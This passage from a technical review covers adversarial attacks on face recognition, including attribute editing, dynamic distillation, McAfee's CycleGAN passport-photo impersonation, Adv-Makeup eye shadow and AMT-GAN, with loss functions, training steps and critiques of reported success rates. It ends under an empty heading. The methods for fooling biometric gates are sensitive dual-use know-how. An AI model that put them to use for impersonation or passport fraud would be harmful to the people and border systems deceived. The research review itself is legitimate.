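In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes*, Khedr, Xiong and He (2023) describe an attack that chooses which attributes to change. It uses StarGAN to change each attribute in turn, measures how far each change moves the embedding, and starts with the attribute that moved it most. They report an 80.5% success rate for impersonation against black-box recognisers. They stopped at two attributes per face because some pictures with more edits no longer looked realistic. *StyleAT* (2026) proposes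 another such attack and a defence.

### Recognisers the attacker cannot inspect

Kakizaki and Yoshida also took pictures computed using one of their recognisers and tested them on the other. Between 22% and 38% were still identified as the target, far more than chance or a plain edit would produce with 100 people. But both recognisers had been trained to identify the same people, and an outsider would not normally know who those people were.

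Kakizaki and Yoshida's figure of 22% to 38% may understate what the method could do, because they report only one margin and it is small. Once a picture gives the target a lead of 0.3 on the surrogate, training does nothing to increase it, and a second recogniser's scores can easily differ by more than that. Qiu and colleagues found that computing pictures to pass a stricter threshold on the surrogate made them much more likely to fool other recognisers. They tested three others at a false-accept rate of 0.1%. Between 11% and 24% of pictures succeeded when they had been computed to pass one surrogate at that same rate, and between 84% and 89% succeeded when they had been computed to pass it at 0.01%.

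They got higher figures with a technique from Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*. The attacker sends pictures to the black-box recogniser *b* and trains a copy *f* to give the same answers. This is called distillation. The simplest version trains the copy once, on ordinary pictures, and then attacks it. The weakness is that the copy has never received an adversarial picture, so it may respond to one quite differently from the original. Dynamic distillation deals with this by alternating two steps:

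1. With the generator fixed, update the copy to reduce E[*H*(*f*(*x*), *b*(*x*))] + E[*H*(*f*(*G*(*x*, *c*)), *b*(*G*(*x*, *c*)))]. The cross-entropy *H* measures how far the copy's probabilities are from the black box's, first on original photographs and then on the generator's current edits.
2. With the copy fixed, update the generator and discriminator as in a white-box attack, using the copy as the recogniser.

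Whenever the generator finds an edit that misleads only the copy, the next round of answers corrects the copy on that edit. Xiao and colleagues compared both versions on two classifiers of small everyday photographs. Copying once gave success rates of 10% and 13%, while alternating gave 79% and 82%.

With dynamic distillation, Kakizaki and Yoshida's attack succeeded in 82% to 89% of cases on VGG16 and 69% to 73% on ResNet50. They ran this test with only 100 people because they lacked time.

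This black-box setting is fairly easy for the attacker, who gets the recogniser's full list of probabilities for as many pictures as they like. The paper reports 200,000 epochs of training, so even if each epoch contained a single batch of 32 pictures, the recogniser would have had to process 6.4 million edited faces. A border gate that opens or stays shut reveals far less per attempt, and somebody would presumably notice the attempts. For an attacker without that access, the transfer figure of 22% to 38% is more relevant.

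### Comparing the edits with a certified defence

Some defences come with a mathematical proof that small changes to a picture cannot alter the recogniser's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight guarantee for one such defence in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the classifier on each and takes the most common answer. The method also calculates a radius for each picture, and no change smaller than that radius can alter the answer. The size of a change is its L2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squared differences over all pixel values.

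Kakizaki and Yoshida applied this defence to their recognisers and found that every radius was below 630, with pixel values running from 0 to 255. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so a change of 630 typically shifts each value by about 1.6 steps. The hair-colour edits had an average size of 14,739 on VGG16, or about 38 steps per value.

The paper gives average distances of about 461 million for makeup and 3.6 million for glasses. These cannot be right, because changing every pixel value from 0 to 255 would produce a distance of only about 98,900. Reading the figures as squared distances doesn't solve the problem, because the hair figure would then mean a change of about a third of a step per value, which is too small to make hair blond. The error probably doesn't affect the conclusion, since visible makeup should easily exceed 1.6 steps per value on average.

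The conclusion is modest, though, because this part of the paper only compares the size of the changes with the radius and gives no success rate for the edited faces against the defended recogniser. The proof doesn't cover changes outside the radius, and the recogniser may still answer correctly there. Kakizaki and Yoshida write that their attack can "bypass" the defence, but they also say that the defence isn't broken, because it was never meant for changes this large.

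### Do people still see the same person?

An impersonation attack of this kind can succeed without fooling the recogniser. The generator could gradually give Ana the nose and eyes of Bea, and the recogniser would then identify her as Bea because the face really did resemble Bea's. None of the losses prevents this as long as the generator can reverse the change.

Kakizaki and Yoshida therefore showed 100 pairs of original and edited pictures to crowdsourcing workers, five per pair, and asked whether both pictures showed the same person. The answer was yes in 76.6% of cases. An earlier version of their paper gives 81.4%.

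Those figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. The test included no pairs of unedited photographs of one person and no pairs of different people, so nobody knows how often the workers would have said yes to those. The two images in each pair also shared a pose, a background and usually clothes, which made it easy to answer yes. Even so, nearly a quarter of the answers were no, which is a little worrying.

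The study supports the claim that most edited faces remain identifiable. The paper also presents the result as evidence that the pictures are "perceptually realistic enough" to preserve identity, but the workers were not asked about realism, and people can recognise someone in a picture that is obviously fake. The only evidence of realism is the sample pictures.

### McAfee's passport photograph

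In August 2020 the security company McAfee published a demonstration that translated the whole face. *Dopple-ganging up on Facial Recognition Systems* (Chick, 2020) describes a man on a no-fly list and an accomplice who is free to travel. The accomplice applies for a passport with a computer-generated photograph that looks like him but matches the man on the list. The man on the list then goes to an automated gate with his face unaltered, and the camera compares him with the stored photograph.

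The team trained CycleGAN on stills of two colleagues, Jesse Chick and Steve Povolny, taking 1,500 of each man from live video, with varied expressions. One generator turned pictures of Povolny into pictures of Chick, and the other did the reverse. An open-source recogniser modelled on Google's FaceNet checked the output during training. In the post, Chick gives no formula for this check but mentions both reducing the distance between embeddings and rejecting pictures that failed to match the right man.

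The recogniser was probably essential for keeping the translated picture's embedding close to Steve's while the picture looked like Jesse. With only one man in each set, the cycle loss does nothing to keep Steve's identity in the translated picture. The second generator produces Steve every time, so it needs to recover only his pose and expression.

The first outputs were badly distorted, and later ones blended the two men. After a couple of hundred rounds, the team had pictures it thought would pass as passport photographs. In a plot of the embeddings, the generated pictures of each man appeared beside the real pictures of the other.

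Three videos show the result, with Steve as the attacker, Jesse as the accomplice and a third colleague, Sam, as a control. When the stored picture was a real photograph of Steve, the system accepted Steve and rejected Sam. With a real photograph of Jesse, it rejected both. With the generated picture of Jesse, it accepted Steve and rejected Sam. Sam's rejection matters because a picture that matched everybody would also have let Steve through.

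This shows that such a picture can exist for one pair of men and one recogniser. Chick reports "high levels of success" but no success rate, and names black-box attacks as possible future work. The gate was an ordinary camera connected to the team's own software. IFSEC Insider quotes Povolny as saying the team would have loved access to a real target system. The recogniser was about 95% accurate in the team's own tests, below the published 99.63%.

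The scenario also needs some luck. Chick concedes that a human officer would likely notice that the traveller was not the man in the passport. Povolny, quoted in CyberHoot's *Facial Recognition Takes A Step Back*, thought the attack less likely to work if the accomplice mailed in a printed photograph for scanning. Printing and scanning lose fine detail, which is also why faint noise fails on paper.

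Generators had been trained to mislead face recognition before McAfee's work, as the NEC paper shows. *Attacks on State-of-the-Art Face Recognition using Attentional Adversarial Attack Generative Network* (2018) had also described a generator whose pictures resemble one person and match another. McAfee called its work the first of its kind, to its knowledge, and combining CycleGAN with a recogniser to make passport pictures may have been new.

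### How this differs from a morph, and from makeup

Passport authorities already knew of a simpler fraud, the face morph, which blends photographs of two people. The basic method aligns the photographs and takes a weighted average of their pixels. Germany had recently moved to ban morphed passport pictures when McAfee published its post. A morph works because it resembles both people closely enough to match each of them. If the embeddings of Ana and Bea were at right angles, a point midway between them would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. A real morph would score lower, but a threshold of 0.40 is far enough below 0.71 that both women could use the passport.

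In the McAfee team's plot, the generated picture of Jesse sits with the real Steve and away from the real Jesse, so it would probably fail to match the man it appears to show. An office that used face recognition to compare the application photograph with an older picture of the applicant, or with the applicant in person, might catch the fraud at the first step, while a good morph would pass.

| | Whom people see | Whom the recogniser matches | What the attacker alters |
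|---|---|---|---|
| Makeup for impersonation | The wearer | The target | The face at the camera |
| Ordinary morph | A blend of two people | Both | The stored photograph |
| McAfee's picture | The accomplice | The attacker | The stored photograph |

Chick contrasts the method with "primitive" averaging, but morphs have since been made with generative models too. *Face Re-morphing* (2026), a paper on detecting morphs by comparing the document with a live image, cites work on morphs made with GANs and diffusion models. McAfee did not report testing its pictures on any morph detector.

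McAfee's translation changed the face that people see while the recogniser still identified it as Steve. Makeup has to do the reverse, changing the recogniser's output while people still see the same person. It is also harder to engineer, because McAfee's generator could set every pixel of a digital file and the man at the gate didn't have to wear anything.

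## Restricting the makeup to the eye region

*Adv-Makeup* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) restricts its generator to the area around the eyes, the opposite extreme from McAfee's approach. The team, from the Chinese company Tencent and two universities, wanted eye shadow that would make the wearer match a chosen person on face recognisers the attacker could not inspect.

*Adversarial Makeup* restricts its changes to the eyes because eye makeup is common, varied and easy to apply, and because face recognition systems rely on that area to tell people apart. In the 2012 makeup tests, eye makeup had also disturbed recognition most. The paper calls its attack "imperceptible", but the eye shadow is visible and is meant to be inconspicuous.

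### Painting inside a mask

Software finds landmarks on the face and uses them to align the photograph. The landmarks around the eyes then define the mask *M* (1 where eye shadow may go, 0 elsewhere). The software also crops the eye region, *O*. The generator *G* adds eye shadow to this crop, and the software pastes only the part inside the mask back into the photograph.

A discriminator compares the generator's crops with crops from photographs of real eye makeup. This is half of a CycleGAN, with no second generator to remove the makeup and no cycle loss. CycleGAN needed the cycle loss to stop the generator from replacing Ana's face with somebody else's, but here the mask already protects most of her face.

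The photographs of real makeup train only the discriminator. The generator doesn't take one as input, so a user cannot choose a particular style. It doesn't take a picture of the target either, so each trained generator presumably works for only one target, as in Kakizaki and Yoshida's experiments.

### Hiding the seam

The discriminator receives only the crop, so it cannot penalise eye shadow that clashes with the skin on the cheeks or forehead. Yin and colleagues found that simply pasting the crop into the photograph caused obvious differences in style and an abrupt change at the boundary. They added three losses to training to reduce these problems.

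The gradient loss deals with the boundary. A gradient in this sense is the difference between neighbouring pixels, written ∇. With *I* for the original photograph, *I*′ for the finished one and ⊙ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and with the mask and crop extended to the size of the photograph, the loss is

L_grad = ‖[∇*I* ⊙ (1 − *M*) + ∇*G*(*O*) ⊙ *M*] − ∇*I*′‖²

The square brackets contain the target differences between neighbouring pixels, taken from the original image outside the mask and from the generated eye shadow inside it. Away from the mask's edge, the finished picture always matches these targets because neighbouring pixels there come from the same image. The loss can therefore be above zero only where one neighbour lies inside the mask and the other outside. There it equals the squared difference between the generated colour and the original skin colour of the same pixel.

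If a pixel at the edge of the mask has a brightness of 180 in the original, painting it at 150 adds 900 to the loss, while painting it at 178 adds only 4. The generator therefore learns to fade the eye shadow out toward the edge.

The content and style losses compare the finished face with the bare one inside VGG16, here a fixed network that has already learned to extract visual features. At each chosen layer, its output is a table *A* with one row per feature and one column per position in the picture. Leaving out the scaling factors, the losses add up the following over the layers:

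L_cont: ‖(*A*[*I*′] − *A*[*I*]) ⊙ *M*‖²

L_style: ‖*A*[*I*′]*A*[*I*′]ᵀ − *A*[*I*]*A*[*I*]ᵀ‖²

The content loss compares features position by position, which helps keep eyelids and lashes in place. The style loss uses the Gram matrix *AA*ᵀ, which measures how strongly each pair of features occurs together across the whole picture. This matrix discards the features' positions, so it describes colour and texture but not layout.

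Both losses would be zero if the generator added no makeup, so they work against the attack, much as the cycle loss does in Lin and colleagues' method. Yin and colleagues gave each of the three blending losses a weight of 0.1 and gave the attack and GAN losses a weight of 1 each.

What the paper calls a blending module consists entirely of these training losses. After training, the method pastes the generator's output through a hard-edged mask, and the paper describes no smoothing afterwards. If the generator hasn't completely faded out the colour at that edge on some face, a line will show.

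### Leaving one recogniser out

The attack loss for a recogniser *F* and a photograph *I*ₜ of the target is

*T* = 1 − cos(*F*(*I*ₜ), *F*(*I*′))

The attack loss falls as the made-up face becomes more similar to the target. Ensemble training, which computes this loss on several surrogate models at once, usually improves transfer because the makeup has to work on all of them. Yin and colleagues argue that the makeup can still overfit by exploiting quirks of those surrogates, and so fail on other recognisers.

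Their answer is a form of meta-learning that they adapted from work on detecting fake faces. It rehearses the move to an unfamiliar recogniser during training. They used three surrogates, and each round of training goes as follows:

1. Choose two surrogates at random. For each one, *i*, compute the attack loss *T*ᵢ(θ), where θ stands for the generator's parameters, and take a trial step to θᵢ′ = θ − α∇*T*ᵢ(θ). Here ∇ is the gradient used in training, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
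2. Compute the attack loss of both trial versions on the surrogate that was left out. Call it *T*_out(θᵢ′).
3. Go back to the original θ and make the real update, which subtracts α∇[*T*ᵢ(θ) + *T*_out(θᵢ′)] for both values of *i*, along with the weighted gradients of the GAN and blending losses.

The left-out surrogate can change from round to round. The attacker also needs access to its internals, because step 3 uses its gradient. A fourth recogniser, not used in training, is the black box in the final test.

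Suppose two settings of the generator's parameters, A and B, make Ana equally similar to Bea on every surrogate. A trial step from A that raises the similarity by 0.05 on one surrogate also raises it by 0.03 on the surrogate left out, while a step from B with the same gain on the first surrogate lowers it by 0.02 on the one left out. Ensemble training ranks the two settings equally because their current losses are equal. Meta-learning ranks A higher because the loss on the left-out surrogate after the trial step is 0.05 lower than from B.

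The general form of this preference comes from approximating the loss for a small step:

*T*_out(θ − α∇*T*ᵢ(θ)) ≈ *T*_out(θ) − α ∇*T*_out(θ) · ∇*T*ᵢ(θ)

The dot product at the end is large when the two gradients point in the same direction. Reducing the left-hand side therefore moves the generator towards parameters where an update that helps fool one recogniser also helps fool another. This should happen more often when the makeup relies on features many recognisers share than when it relies on features specific to one network, so the method should transfer better.

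The size of the improvement depends partly on α, the length of the trial step. If α is tiny, the last term nearly vanishes and the method becomes a slightly reweighted version of ensemble training. The paper also uses α for the weight of the attack loss, sets it to 1 and separately gives a learning rate of 0.001, so it is unclear how far the trial steps went. Three surrogates are also a small sample of the recognisers an attacker might meet.

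### Success on recognisers outside the training

Yin and colleagues tested the attack on four recognisers, IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace. Each was the black box in turn, with the other three as surrogates. An attack counted as successful if the similarity to the target exceeded the threshold for a 1% false-accept rate.

They took 100 bare faces and 10 targets from a makeup dataset of high-quality frontal pictures, which gave 1,000 combinations. They also took 1,000 pairs of different people from LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild), a collection of 13,233 pictures from the web. The table shows the percentage of successful impersonations. The versions "without" meta-learning used ordinary ensemble training.

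| Black-box recogniser | Threshold | Makeup dataset, without | Makeup dataset, with | LFW, without | LFW, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 21.43 | 23.25 | 5.23 | 7.59 |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 56.17 | 59.06 | 15.91 | 17.16 |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 32.61 | 33.17 | 5.06 | 5.98 |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 61.62 | 63.74 | 19.55 | 22.03 |

The attack's success rate on the makeup dataset is high for one that changes only the eye region and has no access to the recogniser. On LFW, though, it fails in at least 78% of cases. Photo quality may explain part of the gap, since Yin and colleagues describe most LFW pictures as low-quality. *Protecting Facial Privacy* later reran the attack on the same makeup dataset and reported much lower success rates.

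Meta-learning helped slightly in all eight comparisons, adding 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points on the makeup dataset and 0.9 to 2.5 on LFW. This consistency suggests the effect is real, but its size is less certain because the paper doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs. Some figures are presumably averages of some kind, because they can't come from testing 1,000 pairs once (23.25% would be 232.5 pairs).

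The generator seems to matter more. On the makeup dataset, even the version without meta-learning beat the best of seven other attacks by 8 to 15 points, depending on the recogniser. Yin and colleagues confined four of the seven, all general noise attacks, to the same mask, so a larger area cannot explain the advantage over those four. A more likely reason is that the noise attacks can set each pixel freely and so easily exploit a surrogate's quirks, while the generator has to produce something like eye shadow. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of ways to hide identity in pictures, describes a similar benefit for another attack. Restricting that attack's patches to what a pretrained face generator can produce narrowed the gap between the surrogate's response and the target's.

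The other three attacks in the comparison used a printed hat sticker, eyeglasses and a general-purpose patch. Yin and colleagues ran each with its original settings and note that such attacks were mostly built for recognisers the attacker can inspect. A black-box comparison therefore puts them at some disadvantage.

The eye shadow's advantage nearly disappears on LFW. It led on all four recognisers by 1 to 3 points with meta-learning, but other attacks did slightly better on two of them without it. The paper's statement that the method "significantly outperforms the competitors" fits the results on the makeup dataset much better than those on LFW.

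### Printed eye shadow on twenty people

For the physical test, Yin and colleagues printed the computed eye shadow as temporary tattoos and stuck them around the eyes of 20 people, balanced by gender and age. They chose 20 targets at random from the makeup dataset. They then submitted photographs of the wearers to two commercial face-comparison services, Face++ and Microsoft's, which return a confidence score for whether two pictures show the same person.

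The paper plots success against the confidence threshold and gives no success rates in the text. On both services, the eye shadow did substantially better than the printed hat sticker and the adversarial eyeglasses. In the example pictures, its scores also held up best when the wearer's head was turned, including when the attacker and the target differed in gender.

This is stronger evidence than Lin and colleagues' results from a single attacker, because it involves recognisers the team didn't help build and 20 wearers. It supports the ranking of the three attacks, but it is weaker evidence of how often an attacker would succeed, since the paper doesn't state whether each person tried one target or all twenty.

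The main paper also reports no trial in which the same people wore ordinary printed eye shadow. Any heavy pattern around the eyes changes the embedding somewhat, but an ordinary one is unlikely to regularly move 20 faces towards 20 particular strangers.

A tattoo also copies the computed pattern much more faithfully than makeup applied with a brush. The printer reproduces the pattern's shape and most of its detail, and the wearer only has to put the tattoo in the right place. The test shows that the pattern can still work after being printed and photographed, but not whether it would work if painted by hand.

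Pi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) designed the attack in *Adv-Eye* to be printed. According to Wang and colleagues, it generates simpler, tattoo-like patches of eye shadow because makeup applied by hand is unstable, and blurs them for robustness. It uses the same kind of meta-learning as Adv-Makeup but replaces the blending losses with two standard measures of visual similarity. Attacks with printed masks and stickers have since used related ways of training against several recognisers, so this kind of training does not depend on makeup.

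### What a small patch costs

A small mask is easier to print and position, and it leaves the rest of the face untouched, so people should have little trouble recognising the wearer. But fewer pixels have to produce the whole change in the embedding.

Experiments with printed patches suggest that covering less of the face does make an attack less effective. One wearer of Sharif and colleagues' glasses succeeded only with a larger pair. *On adversarial patches* (2019) describes using stickers and eyeglasses to attack a face recogniser called ArcFace-100. A nose sticker about 8 centimetres wide failed even in digital images when it was less than about 4 centimetres high, and enlarging it alone did not make it work on a real face. The eyeglasses worked only with thick frames.

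The position of the altered area matters as well as its size. In the same experiments, a forehead sticker worked better for impersonation the closer it was to the eyebrows. The area Adv-Makeup uses is small, but probably one of the best available. Yin and colleagues tested only one kind of mask, so we can't tell from their results how much the restriction weakens the attack. Measuring this would require training the same generator with masks of several sizes, for example around the eyes, around the eyes and mouth, and over the whole face.

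*Protecting Facial Privacy* objects that changing only a patch makes the attack too weak against black-box recognisers, and that the images have "sharp margins" around the eyes. The blending losses were supposed to prevent such margins. It would not be very surprising if they failed, because the gradient loss only discourages a mismatch on the training faces, and the mask still has a hard edge on every new face.

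An image can score well on numerical measures of quality and still have a visible edge. *Protecting Facial Privacy* reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when pixel differences are smaller, of 34.5 decibels for Adv-Makeup and 19.5 for its own method, which changes the whole face. These figures correspond to typical differences of about 5 and 27 on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values. But the 5 is an average over a picture that is mostly unchanged. If the mask covered 5% of the picture, an illustrative figure, the typical change inside it would be about 21. Within the mask, Adv-Makeup might therefore alter the face nearly as much as the other method does.

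The team that raised the objection about margins was promoting a competing method and based the objection on a handful of example images. Yin and colleagues also rely on example images for their opposite claim, that their faces look the most natural. Wei and colleagues list Adv-Makeup among the physical methods whose claims to be inconspicuous rely largely on argument rather than measurement.

*Protecting Facial Privacy* transfers makeup to the whole face, but its goals for future work include makeup confined to a small area, such as the eyes, with a high success rate.

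## Why the attack disturbs cycle consistency, and how AMT-GAN repairs it

*Protecting Facial Privacy* introduces AMT-GAN, short for adversarial makeup transfer GAN. Shengshan Hu, Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues designed it in 2022 to let people post photographs without strangers' software identifying them. It copies makeup from a reference photograph onto the whole face. Unlike Adv-Makeup, it has no mask to protect part of the face from changes, so it relies on a cycle loss to preserve the person's features. Hu and colleagues argue that an attack disrupts this loss, and repairing that damage is central to AMT-GAN's design.

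### What the return trip depends on

In Lin and colleagues' method, the cycle loss worked against the attack by favouring light makeup, which is easier to remove. The way trained generators turn the made-up face back into the original causes another difficulty.

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One generator drew a map from a photograph, and the other restored the photograph from the map. In one example, the photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The map showed the roof as solid grey, yet the restored photograph had every dot in the right place. When the team amplified the contrast of the maps, faint variation appeared in areas that had looked empty, where the first generator had stored the missing details.

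This storage is fragile. Random noise of only 3 levels on a 256-level scale changed the restored photograph almost as much as stronger noise did, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across the map did little harm, so most of the stored information must be in fine detail.

Chu and colleagues point out that the cycle loss has nearly the same form as an adversarial attack, because it trains one generator to make inputs that force the other to output the original photograph.

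Makeup creates a similar need to store information, because if foundation covers Ana's freckles, the generator has to put them back in the right places on the return trip. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) found hidden signals even in translations between two computer-rendered actors who performed the same actions, where little information should be lost. Training with faint noise added to the translated picture before the return trip reduced the squared error of the translation from 32.5 to 22.2, so the hidden signals had apparently made the translation itself worse.

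An adversarial makeup generator adds both makeup and a signal that misleads face recognisers. On the return trip, the generator takes this altered picture as input and tries to restore the original. Hu and colleagues argue that it may then fail to extract the features of the face, so it restores the wrong picture, and training no longer teaches it to add and remove makeup reliably. As a result, the pictures look worse.

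This is plausible but not inevitable. The attack is trained against recognisers, and a pattern that misleads a recogniser need not mislead a generator. The generator also trains on its own attacked pictures, so it could learn to handle them. Chu and colleagues found that the second generator was very sensitive to random noise but worked well when they added small changes produced by the first generator. But if the attack and the stored details both use faint, fine patterns, they may overwrite each other.

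### Removing the attack before the return trip

Hu and colleagues took their generator and discriminators from *PSGAN*, a makeup-transfer network. PSGAN extracts a map of the makeup from the reference photograph and matches each pixel of the other face to the part of the map that belongs there, which helps when the two people have different poses or expressions.

The generator *G* therefore takes two pictures. *G*(*x*, *y*) is the face in *x* with the makeup in *y*. Reversing the order removes makeup, because *G*(*y*, *x*) is the face in *y* with the bare look of *x*. An ordinary cycle loss for this generator would be

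L_cyc = ‖*G*(*G*(*x*, *y*), *x*) − *x*‖₁

plus the same expression with *x* and *y* exchanged.

The repair is an additional network, *H*, which Hu and colleagues call a regularisation module. It takes an attacked picture and should return the same face in the same makeup without the attack. *H* compresses the picture into features and rebuilds it, using blocks of layers developed for sharpening low-resolution images. The revised cycle loss is

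L_reg = ‖*H*(*G*(*H*(*G*(*x*, *y*)), *x*)) − *x*‖₁ + ‖*H*(*G*(*H*(*G*(*y*, *x*)), *y*)) − *y*‖₁

In the first half, read from the inside out, *G* puts makeup on Ana and *H* removes the attack. *G* then takes the makeup off, using Ana's original photograph as the reference. *H* must then remove the attack again, because training makes *G* add one to every face it outputs, including faces without makeup.

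*H* also needs a reason to remove the attack. With *R*ₖ(*x*) for the embedding that surrogate number *k* computes from *x*, its training reduces the average over the surrogates of

1 − cos(*R*ₖ(*x*), *R*ₖ(*H*(*G*(*x*, *y*))))

This is small when the surrogates match the cleaned picture to Ana again. *H* is used only during training. The picture Ana would post comes straight from *G*, because *H* would undo the protection.

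*Cycle-Consistent Adversarial GAN* (2019) had already joined two generators in one cycle, one to attack by adding faint adversarial noise and one to defend by cleaning the picture. AMT-GAN separates cleaning from makeup removal, so the cleaned picture keeps its makeup.

*H* does not prevent the hidden storage that Chu and colleagues found, because *G* can still reduce the cycle loss by storing details in a faint pattern that survives *H*. The noise that Bashkirova and colleagues used is a simpler remedy, but *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) reports that, on faces, noise reduced the hiding somewhat but the pictures lost fine detail. Flipping the pictures, changing their colours or shifting them did not stop the hiding. Hu and colleagues did not compare *H* with any of these alternatives.

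### Copying the colours of the reference

A discriminator checks whether a face appears to be wearing makeup, but not whether the makeup matches the reference. To match it, AMT-GAN uses histogram matching, a standard way to give one picture the colours of another. In each colour channel, the program ranks the pixels of Ana's lips and those of the reference lips by brightness, then gives each of Ana's pixels the value of the reference pixel at the same rank. If three of her pixels had values of 100, 120 and 140 and the reference pixels had 60, 70 and 110, hers would become 60, 70 and 110.

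The program does this separately for the lips, the eye shadow and the skin. The makeup loss is the distance between *G*'s output and this recoloured picture, which only roughly approximates the missing photograph of Ana in that makeup because matching ignores where a colour sits within each region. For example, a sharp line of eyeliner and an even grey lid could have similar histograms.

The final loss uses a face as its own reference. Copying Ana's look onto Ana should change nothing, so *H*(*G*(*x*, *x*)) should equal *x*. The table lists all the losses.

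| Loss | What it penalises in *G* | Weight | Use in training *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | Faces that the discriminators classify as generated | 10 | Same, for *H*'s output |
| Revised cycle | Failure to restore the original | 10 | None |
| Attack | Low similarity to the target | 5 | Low similarity to the original person |
| Makeup | Colours that differ from the recoloured picture | 2 | Same, for *H*'s output |
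| Self-reconstruction | Changes to a face that is its own reference | 5 | Same |

### Attacking several recognisers through random changes

With *z* for the target's photograph, the attack loss averages the following over the surrogates:

1 − cos(*R*ₖ(*z*), *R*ₖ(*T*(*G*(*x*, *y*))))

The average also includes the matching term for *G*(*y*, *x*). AMT-GAN uses several surrogates, as in the ensemble training that Yin and colleagues had compared with their meta-learning. It adds *T*, which resizes the picture or adds random noise to it with a preset probability before the surrogates receive it. Researchers call this input diversity.

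Suppose one version of the makeup raises Ana's similarity to Bea by 0.30 on the untouched picture but by only 0.05 after resizing, while another raises it by 0.22 in both cases. Without *T*, training would favour the first version. If *T* resizes the picture half the time, the averages are 0.175 and 0.22, so training favours the second. An attack that depends on exact pixel positions is also likely to depend on quirks of one network, so selecting against such attacks should improve transfer to other networks.

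Two noise attacks that Hu and colleagues ran for comparison support this. Both could change each pixel value by at most 16 steps and ran for ten iterations. One of them, TI-DIM, also resized its input at random and smoothed its gradients. On CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-quality celebrity photographs, TI-DIM impersonated the target in 15% of cases on FaceNet, compared with 3% for the other attack, and in 36% on IR152, compared with 25%. Smoothing may account for part of the gain. Parlayıcı and colleagues also found that a noise attack computed with random rescaling kept practically all of its effect when they switched from resizing the whole photograph to using an aligned crop, whereas the version without rescaling weakened. Hu and colleagues did not test AMT-GAN without *T*, so how much *T* contributed to their results is unknown.

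### One training iteration

Suppose *x* is a photograph of Ana without makeup, *y* shows Carla with smoky eyes, and the target *z* is Bea. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. Pick Ana's and Carla's photographs at random from the two sets. Bea's photograph stays the same throughout training. *G* produces Ana in Carla's makeup and Carla with a bare face.
2. Keep *G* and *H* fixed and update the discriminators. One learns to tell real made-up faces such as Carla's from the generated picture of Ana, and the other learns to tell real bare faces such as Ana's from the generated picture of Carla.
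3. Keep the discriminators and *H* fixed and update *G*. The surrogates compare randomly altered versions of both generated faces with Bea, and the pictures go through the full cycle, including both cleanings by *H*. The update uses all five losses.
4. Keep *G* and the discriminators fixed and update *H*. The surrogates compare the cleaned faces with the real Ana and the real Carla.

The surrogates themselves never change. Because *G* and *H* take turns, *H* keeps learning to remove whatever attack *G* currently produces.

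After training, *G* can process a new photograph with any makeup reference in a single pass. But according to CGCL-codes' *AMT-GAN* (2022), the project's official code page, the target and the surrogates are training settings, so impersonating somebody else requires training a new generator.

Hu and colleagues also tried ten references with different makeup styles and found that the choice had little effect on attack success. This is convenient for users, but it suggests that the attack depends more on detail that *G* adds along with the makeup than on the makeup style. The experiments with hair colour also suggested this.

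### Results on recognisers outside the training

The main test used 1,000 CelebA-HQ photographs of different people, split into four groups with one target each. Hu and colleagues trained on three recognisers, tested on the fourth, and took the thresholds from Adv-Makeup. The table gives the percentage of photographs that matched the target. TIP-IM protects photographs by adding noise.

| Black-box recogniser | Unaltered | Adv-Makeup | TI-DIM | TIP-IM | AMT-GAN |
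|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 7.29 | 21.95 | 63.63 | 54.40 | 76.96 |
| IR152 | 3.80 | 9.48 | 36.17 | 37.23 | 35.13 |
| FaceNet | 1.08 | 1.37 | 15.30 | 40.74 | 16.62 |
| MobileFace | 12.68 | 22.00 | 57.12 | 48.72 | 50.71 |

AMT-GAN did far better than Adv-Makeup on all four recognisers, but it beat both noise methods only on IRSE50, and its average of 44.9% is slightly below TIP-IM's 45.3%. It did better on 332 bare faces from LADN, a makeup dataset, where it averaged 60.8% against TIP-IM's 54.9% and led on every recogniser except FaceNet. Its attack isn't consistently stronger than noise, so the case for AMT-GAN rests partly on its pictures looking more natural.

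At a false-accept rate of 1%, about 1% of the unaltered baseline photographs should match a stranger, but on MobileFace 12.68% did. Some of the four targets may resemble many people. The thresholds may also be too low for the way the team prepared its images. In a rerun by Parlayıcı and colleagues, recalibrating the thresholds reduced AMT-GAN's success rate from 30.2% to 14.1%.

Later papers often repeat the original figures. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) lists an average of 52.84% for AMT-GAN. This equals the mean of the eight results that Hu and colleagues published, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

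Hu and colleagues tested commercial services and report the mean confidence that a protected photograph and the target's photograph show the same person. On Face++, AMT-GAN scored 64.58 and the runner-up, TIP-IM, scored 61.99. On Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud service, AMT-GAN scored 53.53 and the runner-up, TI-DIM, scored 32.37. The lead on Aliyun is large. However, it is impossible to tell from a mean how many photographs would pass a threshold, and the 2.6-point difference on Face++ might change few decisions.

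None of these tests measures dodging, which matters more for privacy. The attack loss raises Ana's similarity to Bea but has no term that directly lowers her similarity to herself. In *MASQUE*, Kwon and Zhang (2025) tested dodging by comparing each protected photograph with a different picture of the same person, at a false-accept rate of 1%. Averaged over four recognisers and two datasets, AMT-GAN avoided a match in 32.1% of cases, compared with 12.4% for unaltered photographs. The makeup therefore added about 20 percentage points, but the recognisers still matched about two-thirds of the protected photographs. On one of the datasets, IR152 failed to match 14% of protected photographs and 13% of unaltered ones. Kwon and Zhang were promoting a competing method designed for dodging, but their criticism that AMT-GAN dodges poorly follows from its attack loss.

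They also found that AMT-GAN alters parts of the picture outside the face, so the attack is not strictly face-constrained.

### How much the repair contributes

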